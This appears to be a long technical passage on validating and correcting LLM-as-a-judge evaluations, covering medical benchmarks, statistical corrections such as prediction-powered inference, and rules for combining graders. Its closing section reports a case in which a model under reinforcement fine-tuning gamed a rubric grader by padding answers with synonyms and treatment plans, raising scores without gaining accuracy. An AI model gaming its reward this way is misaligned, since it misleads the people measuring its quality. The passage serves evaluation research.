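MedHELM uses a panel of three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) for its 13 benchmarks with open-ended answers. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the panel on two of these benchmarks in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. They recruited 20 clinicians to rate 56 outputs, made up of 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions, for accuracy, completeness and clarity. At least two clinicians rated each output. Each judge model rated the same three qualities, and the panel's score was the average of the nine ratings.

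The researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so that strict and generous raters would be comparable. The panel's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the clinicians with one another. The automatic baselines were the word-overlap score ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words. An earlier version of the study, a preprint from Stanford CRFM, breaks the results down by benchmark:

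| Agreement with clinicians (ICC) | All 56 outputs | Clinical notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge panel | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The data are too limited to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the panel agrees with clinicians more closely than clinicians agree with each other and can stand in for them. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which includes every other number in that column. ROUGE-L matched the clinicians more closely than the panel did on clinical notes, as did BERTScore on patients' questions. These reversals may be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 outputs, and the panel's overall lead may also be due to chance.

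The comparison also favours the panel. Bedi and colleagues compared the panel with the average of at least two clinicians, but compared individual clinicians with each other. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. An ICC of 0.43 between two clinicians corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. If their errors are independent, a third clinician compared with the average of two others should reach an ICC of about 0.50. By this rough estimate, the panel agreed with clinicians about as well as another clinician would, or slightly less well.

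The level of agreement is not high either. An ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, well below GPT-4's 0.56 and 0.66 in HELM Instruct. Clinical notes are harder to judge than everyday advice, and the nine tested models may have written notes of similar quality, which would also lower the correlation.

The researchers did show that the choice of judges matters little. Scores from seven different panels of three judges had average correlations above 0.85. But this only measures whether judges agree with each other, which they can do without agreeing with humans. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, the judge models were consistent with one another, yet each had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators.

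### HealthBench: yes-or-no criteria and thousands of verdicts

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, has a far larger validation set. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, such as whether a response tells the user to seek emergency care. GPT-4.1 judges whether the response meets each criterion. To check these judgments, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 widely used criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 response-criterion pairs, with two to five physicians judging each pair.

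The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which gives the rarer verdict equal weight. A judge that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of medical models, reports a score of 0.672 for the physicians on the same data, with each physician measured against the others who graded the same case. Gemma-4-31B, a newer open-weight judge, scored 0.698. This comparison is fairer than MedHELM's because both the judges and the physicians were compared with individual physicians' verdicts. It supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another,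 at least on these 34 criteria.

However, judges that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. The MeditronFO team had Gemma grade answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the full benchmark. Gemma gave the model 59.9%, compared with 53.0% in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI had graded a different set of answers from the model, but the team attributes the gap to the judges, because its own run used little reasoning and still outscored OpenAI's run with the most reasoning. A third judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the same answers as Gemma and gave them 69.3%.

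Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, but stricter on the 34 shared criteria. The physicians' verdicts cover only the shared criteria, so good agreement with them did not reveal Gemma's leniency on the others. A judge validated on one kind of criterion may therefore be unreliable on another.

### JHealthBench-L: newer judges and a settled standard

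The strongest recent study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently decided whether a response met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested nine judge configurations against the 997 final verdicts.

| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
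| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |
| The two physicians with each other | 0.756 |

All nine configurations scored higher than the physicians did when compared with each other. A fairly small open-weight model tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. Letting a judge reason before answering didn't help, and Qwen's score fell to 0.825 with a moderate amount of reasoning. OpenAI's advice to grade with the latest and most capable model is therefore only a starting point, since a team may find a cheaper judge that does better on its own data.

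These figures still don't show that the judges grade better than a physician, because the judges were compared with the group's final verdicts and the physicians with each other. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the final verdict. The two agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both graded. If the group kept those verdicts, the average physician matched the final verdict on 75.6% of the criteria plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%. This is slightly above the best judge's 0.851, although the two measures aren't identical. The physicians also had an advantage, because their own verdicts contributed to the final ones. The best judges and a single physician were probably about equally accurate here.

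*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. Seven physicians decided by majority vote whether summaries contained particular facts. A panel of ten models agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the evidence that the panel is no worse than one physician is stronger than the evidence that it is better. The question was also narrow, and checking whether a summary contains a fact leaves less room for opinion than rating the summary's quality.

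Hisada and colleagues also found that the criteria themselves can be wrong, which grader validation can't detect. More than a third of the issues they corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first aid, and the criteria for one conversation both rewarded and penalised stopping the same drug. A judge that applies such a criterion correctly will agree with physicians about whether the response meets it but still give the wrong score.

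A criterion that is correct in one country may be wrong in another. The criteria for a Brazilian conversation about chest pain required Brazilian emergency numbers. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 model responses met that criterion. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met it.

### Equal agreement, different mistakes

A model judge can agree with people as closely as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that they don't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. On a question with four possible labels, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. By the usual standard, the judge was about as good as a second expert. But on the responses where both experts chose the same label, which should have been the easy cases, the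 judge chose that label only 44.9% of the time.

When the researchers merged the four labels into two, the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. It could apply the broad distinction but not the finer one. Comparing average kappas would not have shown this, so it makes sense to check a judge separately on the cases where people agree, because errors there are hard to blame on ambiguity.

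Agreement also needs to be checked separately for each quality being rated. The MeditronFO team had a model judge and clinicians compare pairs of medical answers on five qualities. For clinical soundness, the judge's kappa with individual clinicians was 0.48, and the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.51. For safety, the figures were only 0.20 and 0.31. In HELM Instruct, by contrast, harmlessness was one of the easier qualities to agree on. The tasks probably explain the difference. Some of the HELM Instruct instructions were openly harmful, and most people can tell whether a model complied with them, but deciding which of two plausible medical answers is safer takes finer judgment.

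Li and colleagues found a similarly wide range across healthcare. Percentage agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Correlations in 13 studies ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on subjective ones such as counselling. These medians may be too high, since researchers whose judge performed badly have less reason to publish. A team also can't infer from them whether its own judge works on its own task.

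### When people are an unreliable standard

These comparisons treat human ratings as the standard. Critics object that human raters disagree with each other, get tired, and may be less able to answer a question correctly than the model they are grading. If so, a model grader's score may be correct even when it differs from theirs.

Even experts disagree when they rate responses, and physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that doctors also disagree when no AI is involved, citing a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time on a type of borderline case. But raters agree much more on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. If a model grader's scores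 differ from human ratings on a task like that, disagreement among the raters is a poor explanation.

The effect of tiredness is harder to measure. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8% includes both real disagreement about particular cases and lapses of attention. To separate the two, the same physicians would have to grade the same cases more than once.

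There is also some evidence that models can outperform the people who set the standard. For the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer 285 of its cases, each with 30 criteria. Other physicians graded these answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. Eleven leading models met 40% to 52% on the whole benchmark. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers and most of the physicians involved were still in training. Long answers also tend to meet more criteria, and physicians may leave out what they consider obvious. Still, grading takes less knowledge than answering, since a physician who forgot to mention a drug interaction can often recognise that a model's answer got it right.

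The usual response to the critics is to use experts, have several of them rate each output, and report how much they disagree. Each of these measures helps to a limited extent.

Experts catch errors that crowd workers would miss, but their knowledge can be local, as with the emergency numbers. Choosing the right specialist may not reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

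Using more raters reduces random error. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With MedHELM's correlation of about 0.27, the average rating from two clinicians has a reliability of 0.43, rising to 0.65 with five and 0.79 with ten. Ten clinicians cost five times as much as two, and averaging their ratings doesn't correct an error they all make. If a question is ambiguous, adding raters only gives a more precise measure of how they disagree.

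Reporting disagreement among raters at least warns readers that the result can depend heavily on the choice of standard. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. The first figure alone would make the judge look far better than it was.

Disagreement can also show where an evaluation needs repair. In HealthBench conversations labelled as lacking context or ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as in conversations without any uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Adding the patient's age or current medicines to a test case may therefore improve the evaluation more than hiring another physician to grade it. However, Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

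None of these measures solves the problem of model answers that no available rater knows enough to assess. A team can still ask raters narrower questions that they can check, such as whether a cited source supports a claim. It can also have an expert review the cases where the judge and the raters disagree, without telling the expert which verdict is the judge's. This will reveal some mistakes by both the raters and the judge, but not wrong answers that both accepted, because the expert reviews only disagreements.

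## Correcting model-graded scores with a small set of human labels

Besides showing how far to trust a judge, human ratings, or labels, can be used to correct its overall score. glide-py's *Standard annotation budget*, a guide to a Python package for this purpose, simulates conversations of which 10% contain a hallucination, or made-up claim. The judge alone gives a rate of 5.5%, and its confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value) is narrow, at 4.6% to 6.5%, but misses the true rate. A sample of 100 human labels gives 7.5%, with an interval of 3.8% to 11.2% that contains the true rate but is too wide to be much use.

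Correction methods combine many grades from a judge model with a few human labels to produce one estimate with a valid margin of error. They all treat the human labels as correct, so they estimate the score the raters would have given if they had graded everything, and any mistakes the raters make carry over into that estimate.

### Sensitivity and specificity

For pass/fail grades, a team can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate and its error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The team estimates these from outputs that people and the judge have both graded.

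Suppose a share θ of all outputs is good. The judge passes most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

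Suppose a judge passes 80% of the replies from support model A, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83. The judge also passes 80% of model B's replies, with the same sensitivity, but it rejects B's bad replies more reliably, with a specificity of 0.90. B's corrected rate is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, about four points higher than A's.

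Raw scores also shrink differences. With the judge's error rates for model A, a true improvement from 50% to 90% would appear as a rise from 60% to 84%. The judge's score is too high for true rates below 75%, because there are many bad outputs to pass by mistake, and too low for true rates above 75%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. A small denominator magnifies errors in the other numbers. If it is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

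When failures are rare, even a low false-positive rate can badly inflate the measured failure rate. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), 0.1% of items break a content policy. A judge that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless items gives a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true one. The formula can recover the true rate if the team knows the judge's error rates precisely, but not if the judge flags nothing, because there is then no signal to scale up. This happened in one batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions.

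### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes the judge's mean score over a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a smaller labelled set. The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it also works for numeric scores.

Suppose the judge's scores average 0.78 over the large set. On the labelled outputs, human scores average 0.70 and the judge's average 0.76. The judge's scores are 0.06 too high there, so the corrected estimate is 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.76) = 0.72.

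If the two sets don't overlap, the variance of this estimate is:

variance = (variance of human-minus-judge differences) / n + (variance of judge scores) / N

Here n is the number of labelled outputs and N is the number that only the judge has graded. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Judge grades are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the second term tiny, and the margin then depends almost entirely on the first term. With human labels alone, the variance would be that of the human scores divided by n. The method therefore saves labels only if the differences vary less than the human scores do.

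Suppose the human scores have a variance of 0.09 and the differences have a variance of 0.03. With 100 labels and a very large N, the margin falls from ±0.059 to ±0.034. Without the judge, that margin would take 300 labels. A judge that always scores exactly 0.2 too high would do even better, because its differences don't vary. But if the judge's errors are erratic, the differences can vary more than the human scores, in which case adding the judge widens the margin.

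*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the large set − judge's mean on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.78 − 0.76) = 0.71. The software chooses the weight that minimises the variance, so with enough labels a poor judge makes the estimate almost no worse. But it estimates that weight from the labelled data, and *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that with very few labels PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone.

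### Comparing the margins

Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 of model A's replies, and people and the judge have both graded another 200, drawn at random. With A's true rate of 83%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the published variance formulas give these margins:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±1.8 |
| Human labels alone | 83% | ±5.2 |
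| Sensitivity and specificity | 83% | ±8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83% | ±5.3 |
| PPI++ | 83% | ±4.4 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. The sensitivity and specificity correction is centred correctly, but it is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does best, though its advantage over the human labels alone is modest.

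In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no method of this general kind beats a well-tuned PPI++ on pass/fail grades.

They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes as labels. In several cases, the interval computed from the judge's uncorrected scores never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Intervals from the original prediction-powered method were 0.35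 to 0.44 wide, and those from the method based on sensitivity and specificity were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which covers most of the possible range.

However, 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. A simple interval from those labels alone would have been roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so PPI++ corrected the judge's bias but probably did not reduce the number of labels needed. The judges were too weak for this task: their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance.

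Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the sensitivity and specificity correction. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected score to have a lower variance than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 gives a lower variance than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 0.85, the variance is never lower.

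### When a judge saves labels

For PPI++, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

Suppose the company with the support tickets has 1,000 replies and its technician labels one in twenty. If ρ² is 0.4, combining those 50 labels with the judge's grades gives the same precision as 50 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 81 human labels alone. Unlimited judge grades would raise this only to 50 / 0.6 ≈ 83. After a certain point, improving the judge or adding human labels helps far more than having the judge grade more outputs.

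Percentage agreement doesn't reveal the saving, because a judge that passes everything can score high on it but saves no labels.

A judge also tends to save fewer labels on stronger models. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, ρ² is 0.64 if the tested model is right half the time, and each human label is worth up to 2.8 labels used without the judge. If the model is right 90% of the time, ρ² falls to 0.39 and each label is worth at most 1.6, because failures are rare and the judge wrongly flags nearly as many correct answers as there are real failures.

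Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. An unbiased correction of pass/fail grades can then help no more than doubling the number of human labels would. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, the possible saving in human labels with pass/fail judges stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is mathematical, so it also applies to newer models than the ones they tested.

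The limit matters most for teams testing a model that is better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as when the judge has a good rubric or reference answer. Using a strong judge to grade weaker, cheaper models can also reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### How many labels to collect

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system compared, with an absolute minimum of 15. Simulations suggest that a judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each human label counts for roughly one and a half times as much as it would without the judge. Arawjo advises using only the human labels when ρ² is below 0.2.

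Thirty human labels are enough for the method to work properly, but the result is imprecise. For a pass rate near 50%, the margin is about ±18 points without a judge and ±14 with a judge whose ρ² is 0.4. Reaching ±5 points takes about 385 human labels without a judge, 231 with that judge, or 154 with one whose ρ² is 0.6. The figures with a judge assume plenty of judge grades.

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure of about 200 labels for an interval less than ten points wide, but it comes from an easy case. The judge passes 30% of outputs and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. For model A, the same formula requires about 470 randomly drawn labels, more than twice as many as human grading alone would need.

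### Random labels, separately for each system

A team has to draw the labelled outputs at random from the outputs it is scoring. If it picks replies that look interesting, or reads only complaints, the judge's errors on those replies may be very different from its errors on the rest. The team also can't tune the judge on the same labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction. Arawjo points out that even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at disagreements breaks this rule, because the judge will then look more accurate on the labelled outputs than it is on the others.

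Reusing an old system's labels avoids the expense of labelling each new one, but prediction-powered inference then gives the wrong correction if the new system is better or worse than the old one. Suppose the old system's true pass rate was 50% and the judge passed 60% of its outputs, so the correction is −10 points. Applying it to model A's judge score of 80% gives 70% instead of the correct 83%. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 83%, provided the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

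*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can be much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for one model than for another. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, although Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

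| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same judge error rates to both models made the judge's mistake worse, and the resulting interval excluded zero. Only PPI++ identified the better model, but its interval did not contain the true lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's error rates for them didn't differ significantly. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, so finding no significant difference in error rates is not enough to justify sharing them.

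Researchers still apply the same error rates to different groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether 65,704 pairs from different reviewers were similar. The judge did well on the labelled pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. But none of those pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the error rates were the same for such pairs.

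### High agreement doesn't remove the need

In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences between systems that were equally good. In one set-up with pass/fail grades and a kappa of 0.81, this happened about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. The corrected tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5% when the labels were a random sample.

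Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a demonstration with synthetic data, Arawjo compares two versions of an assistant that gives feedback on practice job interviews. One version writes more plainly, and its true score is 1.5 points higher on a 25-point scale, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores and rates it 0.08 points lower. Correcting the scores with fifteen human labels per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's intraclass correlation with the human scores was 0.83, which most teams would consider high enough to trust the judge.

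### What the frameworks offer

Promptfoo had no uncertainty estimates when Arawjo reviewed it in 2026, so it can't produce a corrected interval by itself. The default reports of HELM, OpenAI Evals and Inspect don't include a corrected score either, though users could add one with their own code. Inspect's standard error accounts for the choice of test cases but not the judge's mistakes, so it can make a biased score look precise.

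For now, a team has to export its grades and correct them elsewhere. Arawjo's evalstats, a free Python package, takes a spreadsheet of judge scores and human labels and applies prediction-powered inference. It needs at least 50 judge-graded outputs and can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs. glide-py also offers PPI++, and Lee and colleagues have released code for the sensitivity and specificity correction. All of these require storing the human and judge verdicts on each output separately, as the Promptfoo example does with tone_human and tone_model.

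## Combining several graders on one test case

The corrections in the last section improve a single grader's score. Many test cases have several graders, and a developer has to decide what the result should be when the graders disagree.

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund. The agent verifies the customer's identity, requests the refund with the right details, and writes a friendly message saying the money is on its way. But the payment system rejects the request, and the agent doesn't notice. A state check finds no refund in the database and scores 0. A judge model with a tone rubric gives the message 0.9, and a check of the agent's tool calls scores 1.

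### Averages, required checks and mixed rules

Anthropic lists three ways to turn such scores into a pass or fail. One is a weighted average that has to reach a threshold:

score = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score from grader i and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, the refund case scores (0 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.63, which passes a threshold of 0.6 even though the customer got no money. If every grader has to pass, the case fails. A mixed rule makes some checks required and averages the others.

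The table applies these rules to three attempts at the task. Under the all-must-pass rule, the tone score must be at least 0.7. The mixed rule requires the refund and averages the other two scores.

| Attempt | Refund | Tone | Tool calls | Average of at least 0.6 | All must pass | Refund required, rest at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund issued | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.63, pass | Fail | Fail |
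| Identity check skipped | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63, pass | Fail | 0.45, fail |
| Curt message | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83, pass | Fail | 0.75, pass |

An agent that issues no refund gets the same average score as one that issues a refund without checking who is asking. Under the mixed rule, both fail and the curt but correct attempt passes, which is probably what the company wants.

A developer could give the refund check more weight, but a score of 0 on one check is certain to fail the test case only if that check has more than 1 − threshold of the total weight. With a threshold of 0.6, that means more than 40%, so at most two checks can have that much weight. Doubling the refund check's weight gives it 50% of the total and lowers the first attempt's score to 1.9 / 4 ≈ 0.48. But if someone later adds two more graders with a weight of 1 each, the refund check's share falls to a third, and an attempt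 without a refund can pass again. Making the check compulsory avoids this problem.

Requiring an output to pass every grader can also reject many good answers. If three required graders each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of good answers. Ten such graders would reject 40%. To keep the total at 5% with three graders, each could wrongly fail only about 1.7%. Each added grader catches only the faults it looks for, but it can wrongly fail any output, so it makes sense to require only checks that are both essential and reliable. A database lookup for the refund usually meets both conditions, while a tone rubric usually doesn't.

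A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how far a failed attempt got. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A team can record both the pass-or-fail result and the average score, using the first to decide on a release and the second to track progress between releases.

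### Promptfoo's scoring arithmetic

Promptfoo scores each test case as the weighted average of its assertion scores, with a default weight of 1 for each assertion. In its example, an assertion with a weight of 2 requires the output to be exactly "Hello world", and another with a weight of 1 requires it to contain "world". The output "Goodbye world" passes only the second, so it scores 1/3.

This average decides the result only if the developer sets a threshold for the test case. Otherwise, every assertion with a nonzero weight has to pass. When a threshold is set, the average can override the individual verdicts. Adding a threshold of 0.6 to the refund case therefore turns a failure into a pass, although a developer might expect a threshold to make the test stricter. The same threshold fails a case in which three rubrics all return a pass with a score of 0.5. A threshold on a single llm-rubric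 assertion is safer, because the output then needs both a passing verdict and a high enough score.

To build a mixed rule, a developer can leave out the test-case threshold, list the required checks as ordinary assertions, and put the others in an "assert-set", a group with its own threshold. Promptfoo also uses these groups for votes. If three judges score only 0 or 1, a group with a threshold of 0.66 passes when two of them pass the output. With graded scores, the group can fail even if two judges pass the output, because scores such as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63.

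In the earlier example, a weight of 0 let Promptfoo record the technician's verdict without counting it. The score of a group with a weight of 0 doesn't count towards the average either, but the group can still fail.

Promptfoo doesn't convert scores to a common scale before averaging them. Some similarity measures have no upper limit, and a score of 12 from one of them would far outweigh a tone score of 0.9. Developers can write a scoring function in JavaScript or Python to handle this. The function receives the score for each named metric and returns a pass or fail, an overall score and a reason. It could rescale a similarity score from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, or fail every output without a refund and average the remaining metrics.

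Promptfoo can also calculate composite metrics after the evaluation, such as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × relevance. If a metric in the formula is missing, Promptfoo treats it as 0 and logs the problem only in its debugging log. A misspelled metric name could therefore lower the composite without an obvious warning.

### OpenAI's multi grader

OpenAI's multi grader combines several graders with a formula that the developer writes. In OpenAI's example, a model has to extract a person's name and email address. A text_similarity grader scores the name, so a small misspelling costs little, and a string_check grader requires the exact email address. The formula is:

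(name + email) / 2

An output with the wrong email address can score at most 0.5, and one with the right address scores at least 0.5.

The formula can also contain multiplication, powers and functions such as min and max, so a developer can make a check required by multiplying the other scores by it. In the refund case, refund × (tone + tools) / 2 gives 0 if there is no refund and 0.95 if there is one.

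Equal weights can give very different outputs the same score. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model has to state whether a company's security policy covers a question and explain why. Half the score comes from the verdict and half from the explanation. A correct verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.5, as does a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation.

According to its guide, OpenAI uses the multi grader only for reinforcement fine-tuning, training in which a grader scores the model's answers. The multi grader has little future on OpenAI's platform because reinforcement fine-tuning supports only o4-mini, which is due to retire in October, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

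### Why training needs one number

During reinforcement fine-tuning, the platform samples several answers to each prompt and the grader gives each answer a numeric reward. According to OpenAI, the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-reward answers more likely.

Suppose one answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for tone, while another scores 0.7 and 0.9. The training algorithm has to make one of them more likely than the other, so someone has to choose how to weight the two scores before training can start. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70. If correctness counts for 80%, the first scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.74.

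An evaluation doesn't have to combine its graders' scores into a single result. A person can read both scores, and a hospital and a games company can reach different conclusions from the same report. A single result is needed only when an automated step depends on it, such as blocking a release, and a set of required checks can provide that result without weights.

Training and release decisions also call for different rules. If a model passes each of three checks 20% of the time, independently, it passes all three only 0.8% of the time. Under an all-must-pass rule, nearly every answer would get a reward of 0, and the algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from. OpenAI warns that this kind of training can't help a model that never succeeds. Partial credit solves this problem, but it gives a reward of 0.63 to an agent that promises a refund and doesn't issue one. The separate scores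 are still worth keeping in training, and OpenAI returns them with the combined reward when a developer tests a multi grader.

### Higher scores without higher quality

Training makes the model better at earning a high score, but that makes it better at the task only if the grader is right. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a case where a higher score did not mean better performance on the task. The model had to read a description of a patient and name the most likely outcome or phenomenon in exactly one phrase.

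OpenAI started with a code grader that weighted approximate text matching at 85% and an exact match at 15%. It scored "gallstone ileus" at 0.82 because the reference answer had a space in "gall stone". It scored "hypopituitarism" at 0.48 when the right answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. The model's reward didn't improve during training.

OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as a judge, with a rubric that added up points. An exact match earned 0.15, a clinical synonym 0.35, a disease from the same family 0.35, and a partly matching term 0.15. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers had not become more accurate. The model had learned to pad them with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. When the right answer was "aspirin", it might recommend chewable aspirin at a specific dose plus nitroglycerin. The rubric probably encouraged this padding, which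 could raise a score and rarely lowered it, because points were deducted only for completely unrelated answers.

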